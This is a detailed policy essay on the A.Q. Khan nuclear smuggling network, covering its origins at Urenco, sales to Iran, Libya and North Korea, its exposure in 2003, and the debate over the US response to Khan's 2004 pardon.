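# How the United States handled the A.Q. Khan nuclear network after 2004

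## The Khan network and how it was exposed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s until 2003. He sold it through a network of scientists, middlemen and firms in several countries. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him. The United States, which relied on Pakistan in its war against al-Qaeda, accepted the pardon. American officials never questioned Khan in person, and Washington penalised people and companies in the network but not the Pakistani state. Officials and analysts have argued since then about whether that was a sensible bargain, and much of the argument depends on what the network sold, to whom, and how outsiders found out.

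### Centrifuges and enriched uranium

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, the form of the metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of it, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to more than 93 per cent, though a bomb can work with less. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants usually have to separate them using their small difference in weight.

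*The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research institute, explains how a gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it. The operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a thin upright cylinder, the rotor, whose wall moves at 250 to 600 metres per second. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. Pipes draw off the slightly enriched gas nearer the middle and carry it to the next machine. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a "cascade".

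Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 of these units, and the German centrifuge on which Khan based his better model delivers at least 5 a year. Pakistan's warheads each hold 15 to 20 kilograms of this uranium, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2011). On those figures, 600 to 800 such centrifuges running continuously for a year would make enough for one bomb.

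Most programmes struggle to build the centrifuges. The rotor has to survive enormous strain in a corrosive gas, and it must be finely balanced. Officials at Urenco, the European enrichment company, said a fingerprint on a spinning part could make an early model crash. The machine also needs special bearings, a good vacuum and a very steady power supply. A government that can buy proven drawings, sample machines and a list of suppliers avoids years of trial and error. Since nearly all the parts have uses in civilian industry, it can buy many of them under some other description.

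### From Urenco to Khan Research Laboratories

Khan gained access to centrifuge technology through his job. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he earned a doctorate from Leuven in Belgium in 1972, then joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had set up to supply their power stations with fuel. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, though he had no clearance for it. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him its most advanced German designs to translate, and he had the papers to himself for 16 days. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan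 had planted him at FDO.

Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in 1976. Its plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and in 1981 Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). KRL supplied the enriched uranium, while a rival body, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, developed the first weapons, so Khan's popular title of father of the Pakistani bomb overstates his role. KRL built two main centrifuge models, the P-1 and later the P-2, which had a rotor of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, and could spin about twice as fast.

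A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but he won on appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. The Dutch could have arrested him earlier, but Laufer records that American intelligence officers twice talked them out of it because the Americans wanted to keep watching him.

Pakistan did not have the industry to make centrifuges on its own, so Khan bought the parts abroad, often from the firms that supplied Urenco. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes. Their government had asked them not to, but no export ban covered the tubes. Western control lists named centrifuges and their major parts but left out many of the basic components, and Khan's buyers exploited these omissions. They gave false names for the final user or ordered goods just below the listed specification.

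The same channels could also carry exports. In the mid-1980s KRL moved on to the P-2 centrifuge and had P-1 parts left over. At about the same time, Khan began ordering roughly twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence services noticed the orders but could not explain them because they assumed he was buying only for Pakistan. By the end, Khan was acting as a broker, and some equipment went from workshop to customer without passing through Pakistan.

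### What the customers received

Iran was the network's first customer. In 2005 it showed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, a handwritten page recording an offer from 1987. The offer covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a "complete plant" and materials for 2,000 machines (IAEA 2006). Iran told the IAEA (2005) that it had taken only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges from the network. Iran made a bigger purchase in the mid-1990s. It has acknowledged receiving 500 sets of P-1 centrifuge components, with designs, in two shipments, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. It also obtained drawings of the P-2 centrifuge. Laufer's chronology also lists P-2 parts, whereas Pakistan's government maintained that it had traced nothing to Iran after the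 P-1 shipments of 1989 to 1991. The Iranian figures rely heavily on what Iran chose to declare and are best read as a minimum.

Libya's purchases are much better documented, because Libya later opened its programme to inspectors and gave details of its payments. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) sets out the sequence. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, and the Libyans declined because they thought the work beyond them. They struck a deal around 1990 that brought some drawings and components, then stalled under the UN embargo of 1992. In 1995 they came back. The deliveries that followed were these:

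- in 1997, 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200;
- in September 2000 and February 2001, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, out of 20 tonnes that the two sides had discussed;
- in September 2000, two P-2 centrifuges as samples, after which Libya ordered 5,000 more and then raised the order to 10,000;
- in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon;
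- from December 2002, P-2 components in large quantities.

The IAEA calls Libya's centrifuges L-1 and L-2; they correspond to the P-1 and P-2. The order for 10,000 machines was the one that alarmed governments. At 5 separative work units each, they could have produced about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, which is consistent with Breivik and Toft's estimate of ten bombs a year. Libya never came near that capacity. The P-2 deliveries included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a single machine from them. It also had not finished any of the P-1 cascades by April 2002, when it packed up the equipment and moved it for security reasons. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had begun work on the weapon design, parts of which were in Chinese. Its inspectors worried more that members of the network kept much of their sensitive information, including material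 on weapon design, in computer files that anyone could copy.

The evidence on North Korea is thin. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, and KRL developed Pakistan's Ghauri missile from a North Korean one, which led many analysts to suspect a trade of centrifuges for missiles. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles with money. Laufer dates the nuclear transfers from about 1997 but warns that this date is highly uncertain. The transfers Laufer lists are discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some uranium hexafluoride. A Pakistani official involved in the investigation of Khan said that North Korea had ordered P-1 components between 1997 and 2000, and an American intelligence source said the order was enough for about 2,000 centrifuges. No inspector has checked any of this, and North Korea denied at the time that it had an enrichment programme.

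Some potential customers turned the network down. An Iraqi memo from 1990 records an offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment, which Iraq appears to have refused because it suspected a trap.

### Dubai and the Malaysian factory

Goods and money for these deals passed mostly through Dubai, where Khan's closest associate, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, ran a family computer company, SMB. Tahir had met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioners to KRL. The Royal Malaysia Police questioned Tahir at length and published his account in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). He said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir shipped them on from Dubai, and an Iranian brought the payment of about $3 million in cash in two briefcases.

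Libya's order was too large to fill from KRL's leftovers, so the network had the parts made. In 2001 Tahir placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. He told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas business in Dubai. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had supplied Khan since the 1980s, came to supervise. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades that no export rule covered, and cut it into 14 types of component. As each part was finished, Tinner collected his drawings and erased the copies from the factory's computer. Between December 2002 and August 2003 SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai. Laufer describes the contract as 25,000 components for $13 million, but the police put its value at 13 million Malaysian ringgit, about a quarter as much.

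The police said that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making, and that even Malaysia's own nuclear experts, shown photographs of the parts, could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. This account is plausible because the parts look like pump housings, but American officials doubted it. Breivik and Toft point out that the prime minister's son owned SCOPE's parent company.

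Accounts also differ on how tightly Khan controlled the network. The White House's *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD* (2004), a speech by President George W. Bush, describes Khan as the network's director and chief salesman and Tahir as deputy, shipping agent and money launderer. Tahir told the police that the network was loose, with no real hierarchy, though a deputy under investigation might be expected to say that. The IAEA's findings on Libya fall between the two. The centrifuge know-how came from one source, but intermediaries farmed out the manufacturing. The IAEA lists 13 countries from which components and equipment came, and a workshop in any one of them might see only its own part of the order.

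### How the network came apart

American officials took their suspicions about KRL scientists to Pakistan in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* reports that Pakistan responded with an investigation, which found large sums in several scientists' personal accounts. In March 2001 Musharraf forced Khan to retire from KRL, then praised him lavishly at a farewell dinner. Tahir's order with SCOPE, the weapon documents for Libya and the large P-2 deliveries all came after Khan retired. As late as spring 2003, the State Department announced that it had too little evidence to penalise KRL over nuclear deals, though it was penalising KRL over missile deals.

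Discoveries about the network's customers then added to the pressure. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went there in 2003 and, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen* reported that November, noticed that the centrifuges closely resembled Urenco's. The inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran had always described its programme as home-grown, but it had to admit that it had foreign suppliers in order to argue that the traces had arrived on imported equipment.

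The decisive evidence came from the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. American and British intelligence officers followed a consignment of SCOPE's parts from Malaysia to Dubai and watched handlers load it onto the ship. German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted after it passed through the Suez Canal, and on 4 October 2003 searchers removed five containers at the Italian port of Taranto. The manifest listed the contents as used machine parts, but the containers held 2,208 centrifuge casings, the same number of molecular pumps (which keep the gas out of the vacuum around the rotor) and thousands of smaller fittings. The searchers missed one container of centrifuge parts, which the Libyans themselves reported after it reached Libya in March 2004.

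Events moved quickly after the seizure:

- In October 2003 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, met Musharraf in Islamabad and laid out detailed evidence against Khan.
- On 10 November officers of the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, asked the Malaysian police for help with Tahir and SCOPE.
- In late November, after a letter from the IAEA about Iran's centrifuges, Pakistan detained its first KRL scientist, Mohammed Farooq.
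- On 19 December Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. It had already been discussing the idea with American and British officials, who confronted it with the cargo. It then disclosed where it had bought its equipment.
- In January 2004 Pakistan detained more of Khan's colleagues, barred its weapons scientists from leaving the country and dismissed Khan from his remaining post as a government adviser.
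- On 4 February Khan appeared on television. He took full responsibility, spoke of "errors of judgement" and said that no official had ever authorised the sales.

A week later Bush presented the affair as a triumph for American and British intelligence, whose officers had shadowed the network for years. The seizure of the ship supports his account of the last stage, but the public record of the earlier years is less favorable to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the CIA's unclassified half-yearly reports to Congress on weapons technology never named Pakistan among the key suppliers. The agencies may have known more than they published. Washington and Islamabad also disagreed over who had been slow to act. Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the United States had been passing on information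 for years, while Musharraf said that he had received no evidence until October 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, called the case "the tip of an iceberg" and said that Khan had not worked alone.

### American policy before 2004

By then Washington had already changed course on Pakistan's own bomb several times, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut off aid after the discovery of the Kahuta programme, under a law against helping countries that acquired enrichment technology. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, advised him that nonproliferation could no longer determine security policy. In 1981 Congress let the president waive the penalty for six years and voted $3.2 billion in aid over the same period, while Pakistan's agents went on buying parts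 for the bomb. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 made aid conditional on the president certifying to Congress each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so in increasingly guarded terms. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush told Congress that he no longer could, and the United States suspended all military and most economic aid. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 brought further sanctions. Washington soon waived most of them, but Musharraf's coup the following year and unpaid debts kept Pakistan ineligible for most assistance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan again. It lifted the remaining test sanctions, and George W. Bush's administration sought a five-year aid package of $3 billion, close in size to the one from the 1980s.

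## The Bush administration's case for accepting the pardon

The Bush administration accepted the pardon within two days of Khan's confession. Over the rest of 2004, its officials argued that ending the network mattered more than punishing Khan, and that only Musharraf could end it inside Pakistan.

### The first week

At the start of February, Khan signed a 12-page confession, which Pakistan kept secret. The public heard only his short television address of 4 February. Its transcript, *Text of Abdul Qadeer Khan apology* (Khan, 2004), names no customers, dates or goods. In the address, Khan asked for the nation's pardon, said his subordinates had acted in good faith on his instructions, and urged Pakistanis to stop speculating about the affair. The same day, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher declined to hold Pakistan's government responsible, according to Dawn's *US reposes confidence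 in probe* (2004).

On 5 February Musharraf announced that he had accepted his cabinet's recommendation to pardon Khan, whom he called a national hero who had made mistakes. He said IAEA officials could come to Pakistan to hear the results of the country's own inquiry, but he would not give them documents or allow an independent investigation. The Christian Science Monitor described the decision as a "full pardon" and noted that two weeks earlier Musharraf had called proliferators "enemies of the state" and promised to punish them.

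Reporters spent much of that day's briefing asking Boucher whether the United States was satisfied. According to the State Department transcript (2004), he said that Washington wanted Pakistan to find and stop everyone involved and to share what it learned with other countries. He called the pardon "a matter for Pakistan to decide", and not one for the United States "to sit in judgment on". A reporter asked whether other smugglers would now expect to escape punishment by apologising and handing over information. Boucher replied that the case set no precedent. He did not rule out sanctions, which he said would depend on the facts and on American law.

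News agencies summarised Boucher's position as being that the pardon was Pakistan's "internal matter", as in Rediff's *US supports A Q Khan pardon* (2004). Boucher does not seem to have used those words, but the Congressional Research Service quotes Colin Powell, the secretary of state, describing the investigation as "a Pakistani internal matter" at a press conference in Islamabad on 18 March.

Powell first spoke about the pardon on 6 February, at the United Nations in New York. Dawn reported that he accepted Musharraf's decision as a matter between a Pakistani citizen and his government, but said he would discuss it with Musharraf. He also called the exposure of the network a success for the international community. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, admitted that a pardon "sounds rather odd" during a campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he too declined to criticise Musharraf,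 who had to manage his own country's politics.

Powell telephoned Musharraf that weekend. On Monday 9 February he told reporters that he had asked for the network to be "pulled up by its roots" and that Musharraf had promised to share everything Pakistan found. He also said Musharraf had "reminded" him that the amnesty was conditional. The public had not known about the condition, as The Washington Times (2004) pointed out, and Pakistan's Foreign Ministry confirmed it only after Powell spoke. Two days later Pakistan charged four civilian scientists and three retired military officers with proliferation crimes, and its foreign minister said the investigation would spare nobody, including Khan.

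### What "conditional" covered

Powell did not explain on 9 February what he meant by "conditional", and the American and Pakistani governments later used the word differently. Pakistan's Foreign Ministry said that the pardon applied to the charges made so far, to which Khan had confessed, and was not a "blanket pardon". On 26 February Powell told the Senate Budget Committee that Khan had to meet the condition of "full and open disclosure", according to Dawn's *'Musharraf kept US abreast of N-issue'* (2004). In interviews on 9 March he said that a conditional amnesty "can be taken away". The Washington Times reported another condition, that all leaks of nuclear information must end.

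The difference would have mattered if, for example, Khan had sold equipment to a fourth country and not admitted it. Under Pakistan's definition, prosecutors who discovered the sale could charge him, because the pardon had never covered it. But Khan would have had a reason to stay silent, since admitting the sale could expose him to a new charge. Under Powell's definition, he would have had a reason to admit the sale, because he would keep the pardon only if he did. Under either definition, Pakistani officials would decide whether Khan had met the pardon's terms, because only they questioned him. In pardoning Khan, Musharraf also let him keep the many millions of dollars he had made, the Congressional Research Service notes.

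### The argument for the policy

No official seems to have set out the whole case in one place. Put together, the public statements of 2004 and the reasoning behind American support for Musharraf give an argument with five premises:

1. The goal was to end the network, not to punish Khan. Powell called stopping further sales "goal number one". The network stretched far beyond Pakistan, so other governments needed information about it more than they needed a conviction.
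2. Only Musharraf could shut down the Pakistani end. He was both president and head of the army, whose personnel guarded the nuclear laboratories, and Pakistan had insisted on investigating by itself. Armitage, Powell's deputy, told a Japanese newspaper that individuals were to blame, not the government, and that Pakistan had been "very forthright" about proliferation, according to Rediff's *Pakistan government clean* (2004).
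3. Putting Khan on trial could have toppled Musharraf. Powell told the senators that Pakistanis saw Khan as a national hero. A senior American diplomat said that the risk of a political backlash may have influenced the pardon, as reported in VOA's *US Declines to Pass Judgment on Musharraf's Pardon of Nuclear Scientist* (2004).
4. Musharraf's fall would have endangered the campaign against al-Qaeda and the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Officials were reluctant to say this about the Khan case in public. When a reporter asked Boucher whether fear for Musharraf's hold on power explained the mild American response, he answered only that the concern was to stop proliferation.
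5. Disgrace and confinement had already put Khan out of business. Powell said that Khan had perhaps been the biggest proliferator ever but "is not any more".

If all five are true, a trial would have risked a great deal for little gain. Like a prosecutor's deal with a witness, the policy let one guilty man escape punishment so that investigators could reach the others. Powell told the Senate that Musharraf had granted the amnesty partly to help uncover the network. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The New York Times that the policy was "Machiavelli with a purpose". He thought it worthwhile if Pakistan was secretly helping enough to map the whole network and shut it down, but he worried that Pakistan might help just enough to keep American money coming.

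The administration's supporters could also point to how far Pakistan had moved. The Washington Times reported that Powell had raised the problem with Musharraf by telephone in March 2003 and warned him of coming penalties on KRL. Yet senior Pakistani officials were still dismissing the accusations a few weeks before the confession. Now Pakistan had admitted the sales to Iran and Libya and acted against Khan and his colleagues. At the 2004 hearing *The President's International Affairs Request for Fiscal Year 2005*, Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on International Relations, praised a "surprisingly successful effort" to persuade Musharraf to act. Hyde said that disclosures from Pakistan and Libya were exposing a black market that outsiders had understood only in outline.

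Bush went further during his re-election campaign, saying in a televised debate on 30 September 2004 that the network "has been brought to justice", according to the transcript in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Crooked Timber's *National humiliation* (2004) recorded CNN's objection that Khan was living in a villa with a pardon and that none of his associates had stood trial. Three days after the debate, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, defended the claim on CNN, arguing that Khan had lost the work he loved most and that his "national humiliation" was justice for what he had done.

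Rice's defence is partly persuasive, because Khan had spent decades building a reputation as the saviour of his country and then had to apologise to it on television. But Bush's claim was about the network, and humiliating its leader did not affect the brokers and workshop owners in other countries. According to Dawn's *'A. Q. Khan's network put out of business'* (2004), Rice said in the same interview that members of the network "are being brought to justice", a more modest claim than Bush's.

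### The commitment to Musharraf

While its officials defended the pardon, the administration strengthened its formal ties with Pakistan. On 26 February, the day of Powell's Senate appearance, Bush determined in *Presidential Determination No. 2004-25* (White House, 2004) that Pakistan was cooperating in the war on terrorism. On 24 March he waived the coup-related bar on aid to Pakistan.

Powell had announced a larger step in Islamabad that month. The United States would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a legal status that countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia already held. Bush made the designation on 16 June. It gave Pakistan privileges including faster access to surplus American military equipment. Dawn's *Status of non-Nato ally formalized* (2004) reported that it also exempted Pakistan from suspensions of American military aid. Bush's order, published in the Federal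 Register as *Designation of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan as a Major Non-NATO Ally* (2004), is two sentences long and sets no condition concerning Khan or his network.

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, made the most careful case for the general policy in its report that July. It acknowledged that Musharraf had contributed to Pakistan's problems but concluded that his government "represents the best hope for stability in Pakistan and Afghanistan". It advised the United States to maintain its level of aid and make a difficult long-term commitment, with support ranging from military aid to better schools, as long as Pakistan's leaders kept making difficult choices of their own.

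The commission based this advice partly on the history of broken American commitments. Pakistanis had long complained that the United States treated them as "allies of convenience", and the aid cut-off of 1990 had reinforced that belief. Another break with Pakistan might teach its leaders to cooperate only during a crisis. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice-chairman, called a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon "the ultimate nightmare", and a break might also weaken the government that kept Pakistan's nuclear weapons away from terrorists.

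However, the commission's advice supports only part of the case for the pardon. The Congressional Research Service says that the commission's report addressed Pakistan's nuclear sales only indirectly. The report repeated Musharraf's assurance that Pakistan did not barter its nuclear technology, noted that concerns about proliferation were long-standing, and made general proposals on smuggling rather than ones aimed at Pakistan. The commission gave reasons for keeping Musharraf in power but did not say how much the United States should overlook to do so.

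### Which premises can be tested

The administration's preference for ending the network over punishing Khan is a judgement about priorities, so evidence cannot settle it. The other four premises are claims about what happened or would have happened. Two of them, that Musharraf could shut down the Pakistani end of the network and that Khan was out of business, can be checked against later events.

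The administration's own statements about Musharraf's cooperation were mixed. In April 2004, Gollust (2004) reported, American officials said that Pakistan had passed on "significant amounts of information" from Khan's interrogation. They were responding to a newspaper story that North Korea had shown Khan what it said were three nuclear bombs. Armitage also said that American intelligence agencies were getting the cooperation they needed, but on 29 April he told Congress that the administration was "impatient for even greater efforts from President Musharraf". The Congressional Research Service cites a December 2004 New York Times report that Pakistan had given the administration little new information about where Khan got the plans for a nuclear weapon. This was a serious gap because those plans were among the most dangerous things the network sold.

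Powell's claims about the network's end also look premature. In March 2004 he said that "the network is destroyed", according to Dawn's *Powell denies deal over Khan issue* (2004), though in the same sentence he described its parts as still "being ripped up". In December, according to Dawn's *State Dept report criticizes Dr Khan* (2004), an unnamed American official said Musharraf had told Bush that uncovering the network's remaining elements was "absolutely in Pakistan's interest". In March 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, told reporters in Islamabad that she wanted to be certain that the network's "tentacles are broken up as well", The Washington Times (2005) reported. These remarks suggest that removing Khan had not fully dismantled the network, though none suggests that he had gone back to selling.

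It is harder to judge whether a trial would have toppled Musharraf. A survey in March 2004 found that 86 per cent of Pakistanis viewed him favourably, which suggests he was strong enough to take the risk. But the survey took place after he had pardoned Khan, so it cannot show how popular he would have been if he had prosecuted him. In the same survey 65 per cent said they supported Osama bin Laden, so approval of Musharraf did not imply approval of his alliance with Washington. He also faced hostility in parliament. Even without a trial, opposition parties accused his government on 16 February of humiliating Khan and appeasing the United States, and the Congressional Research Service describes him as dependent on an alliance of Islamist parties for his majority. He had also recently survived two attempts on his life. A backlash was a reasonable fear, though the evidence does not show that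 it would have brought him down. The administration was also inconsistent about Khan's popularity. The official who described Musharraf's conversation with Bush said that Pakistanis regarded Khan as a "traitor to Pakistan".

Musharraf's fall may have endangered Pakistan's nuclear weapons less than the argument for accepting the pardon implies. The Congressional Research Service found that most analysts expected the army to keep running Pakistan without him, perhaps under martial law if he died violently. After September 2001 he had removed pro-Taliban officers from senior posts and promoted men he trusted, who would probably have kept control of the weapons. But they might have been less willing than Musharraf to help against al-Qaeda, so his fall was a more plausible threat to counterterrorism than to the arsenal.

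The argument also compares the pardon only with a trial. Washington could have accepted the pardon and still pressed to question Khan privately, which would have put much less strain on Musharraf than a public prosecution. American officials said they had not asked for access and did not believe they needed it.

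## The critics' case for holding Pakistan to account

Opponents of the pardon included arms control specialists, editorial writers and members of Congress from both parties. Many accepted that the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. They objected that Washington had asked for too little in return, and that it had made the same mistake with Pakistan in the 1980s.

### The reaction in February 2004

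American newspapers criticized the pardon. *A Pardoned Proliferator* (2004), a Christian Science Monitor editorial published the next day, called the deal a "sham" and complained that a Pakistani could get rich selling nuclear technology and then receive "a slap on the wrist". It argued that Pakistan should accept nuclear inspections and make amends.

Dawn's *Pardon invites US media criticism* (2004) collected other reactions. The Washington Post accused Musharraf of trying to "whitewash" Pakistan's sales by blaming one scientist. The New York Times called the confession a "piece of theater" and had no doubt that Pakistan's military knew of the trade. But it allowed that the deal might be excusable if Washington had "accomplished something behind the scenes", since Musharraf sometimes needed to look defiant at home.

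Stephen Cohen, a South Asia specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought the story that Khan had acted alone was convenient for both sides. In *Out of the Nuclear Loop*, Cohen (2004) wrote that it suited Washington because the hunt for al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders took priority over other concerns. In *Editor's Note*, Hakim (2004), the editor of the Pakistani magazine Newsline, wondered whether Khan had secured his freedom by threatening to expose others. Hakim's only evidence was a rumour of a smuggled tape recording, though The Christian Science Monitor suspected much the same.

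Musharraf gave the critics further grounds for criticism that weekend. He had let Khan keep his money, and he told a British newspaper that there had been good reason not to look into where it came from before Pakistan tested its bomb in 1998 (The Washington Times, 2004).

### Disclosure, punishment and penalties

The critics wanted three different things, though many of them asked for all three together:

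- disclosure, meaning a full account of what the network had sold, to whom and through which suppliers;
- punishment of Khan and his Pakistani colleagues;
- penalties on the Pakistani state, such as a halt to aid or arms sales.

A critic could want disclosure without the other two. In January 2004, before Khan confessed, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2004) argued that Washington needed a full accounting of past transfers more than it needed to embarrass Pakistan's government. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, took a similar line at *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), a joint hearing of two House Foreign Affairs subcommittees. He doubted that Pakistan could let Americans interrogate a national hero, and he expected little from a polite visit by an embassy official. He wanted Pakistan's records on the network's European and American suppliers, reasoning that the prosecution of a Danish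 company would not cause riots in Karachi. He also asked whether Washington should offer concessions on Pakistan's nuclear programme in exchange for the files.

Sherman's proposal avoided the administration's main worry, that pressing Musharraf over Khan might topple him. Lisa Curtis of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, opposed putting conditions on aid but agreed that handing over the records would not cause unrest. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official who had edited a study of the network, saw a different obstacle in Pakistan's continued reliance on those suppliers for its own weapons programme.

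The demands can also conflict. A man who expects a trial has good reason to keep quiet. Suspending aid can encourage disclosure only if Washington will lift the suspension once Pakistan cooperates, but a suspension meant as punishment would continue whatever Pakistan revealed. In 2005 Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, proposed pressuring Pakistan by stopping arms sales until the United States had a complete picture of the network, but a House committee voted the idea down. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide, told a House subcommittee at the 2006 hearing *The A.Q. Khan Network: Case Closed?* that he did not know whether withholding arms would get Pakistan to produce Khan, but that it made little sense to supply them in the meantime.

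Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani diplomat, asked for less than the other critics. In *Why the General amnesty?* (2004), he argued that the United States could keep supporting Musharraf if it also questioned his actions. He cited the crisis of 1971, when Washington did not publicly pressure Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, over his use of force in what is now Bangladesh. Yahya Khan wrongly concluded that the Americans would rescue him.

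Weiss, who had helped write the main American nonproliferation law of 1978, made the fullest case in *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, which the Arms Control Association published about a year after the network's exposure. His article and the testimony at the two hearings support a five-part argument. First, nobody can know that the network has closed until outsiders question Khan. Second, a state that goes unpunished for its laboratory's sales learns that such sales carry little penalty. Third, other suppliers learn the same. Fourth, sparing a partner weakens American demands on Iran and North Korea. Fifth, the 1980s had already shown the results of such bargains.

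### Whether the network had closed

Ackerman told the 2006 hearing that Washington got its information by giving questions to the Pakistani government, which passed them to Khan and returned what it said were his answers. Nobody outside Pakistan could tell whether the answers were true or even came from him. The IAEA had no better access. China Daily (2004) reported that in February 2004 the agency had not asked to interview Khan because it knew Pakistan would refuse. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that about 50 people had taken an active part in the network, and he challenged a congressman to name 20 of them.

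The administration sent nobody to the hearing. Its public position was the one Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had given in June 2004, when he said he was confident that "the network has been dismantled".

Andrew Koch, a journalist who had investigated the network, offered evidence to the contrary. In March 2004, a month after the pardon, Swiss police stopped a shipment of 60 tons of aluminium tubes for centrifuges on its way from Russia to Pakistan. The dealers tried again through a new middleman in Britain, and the United Arab Emirates seized the goods. But the intended buyers were in Pakistan's own weapons programme, and Koch could say only that the tubes might have gone on to foreign customers. When Sherman asked who would now buy from Pakistan, and why Pakistan would sell, Weiss agreed that nobody knew. A year later Fitzpatrick testified that he saw no evidence that the network was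 still operating, though some members might be lying low. The critics could show that Pakistan still used Khan's old contacts to buy goods for itself, but they had very little evidence of continuing sales.

The critics' narrower point, that Washington could not check, was much stronger. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2009, after Pakistan lifted restrictions on Khan, a State Department spokesman said he "remains a serious proliferation risk". That is hard to reconcile with Powell's 2004 assurance that Khan was no longer a proliferator.

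Some critics of Pakistan still doubted that interviewing Khan would help. Tom Tancredo, a Colorado Republican, said in 2006 that Pakistani officials would control the conditions, so Washington should concentrate on forcing Pakistan's government to reveal what it knew. Albright replied that even Khan's written answers had been valuable, and that an honest interview could help identify other members of the network and clarify what Iran had bought. Who was right depends on how much Khan knew that investigators could not learn from Libya, the arrested middlemen and the network's records.

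### Whether Pakistan paid a price

Critics argued that Pakistan was better off after the Khan network was exposed than before. It had become a major non-NATO ally, and Bush planned to sell it F-16 fighters. In May 2006 it released Mohammed Farooq, the first KRL scientist it had detained and the last it still held. It had prosecuted none of Khan's colleagues, and it implied that the case was closed. The Heritage Foundation's *It's time for wrath over Khan* (2006) contrasted $700 million a year in American aid with Pakistan's refusal to let Americans question Khan. From the left, The Nation's *Pakistan and the True WMD Threat* complained that "nothing has changed". Ackerman said Bush had given Pakistan a giant "get out of jail free" card.

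The administration's reply, which Armitage had given in 2004, was that individuals were to blame, not Pakistan's government. But Edward Royce, the California Republican who chaired the 2006 hearing, said that either officials had been complicit or Khan had exported enrichment technology for years without attracting their attention, and he called both possibilities "deeply troubling". A penalty could be useful in either case, because it would give even a negligent government a reason to watch its laboratories. How severe it should have been depends on how much Pakistan's leaders knew, since a penalty that suited a government that had organised the sales would be excessive for one that had failed to notice them.

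Pakistan did face some consequences. Royce and Curtis both thought the Khan affair ruled out a civilian nuclear agreement like the one Washington was negotiating with India. Whether that counts as a penalty depends partly on whether Washington would otherwise have offered Pakistan such a deal.

### What other suppliers would learn

Royce said the pardon had sent "a very unfortunate signal" to anyone thinking of selling nuclear technology. Albright wanted Pakistan to prosecute the network's Pakistani members so that nobody would be tempted to take Khan's place. Boucher had said the case set no precedent, but other traders would judge by what had happened to Khan, who had kept his fortune.

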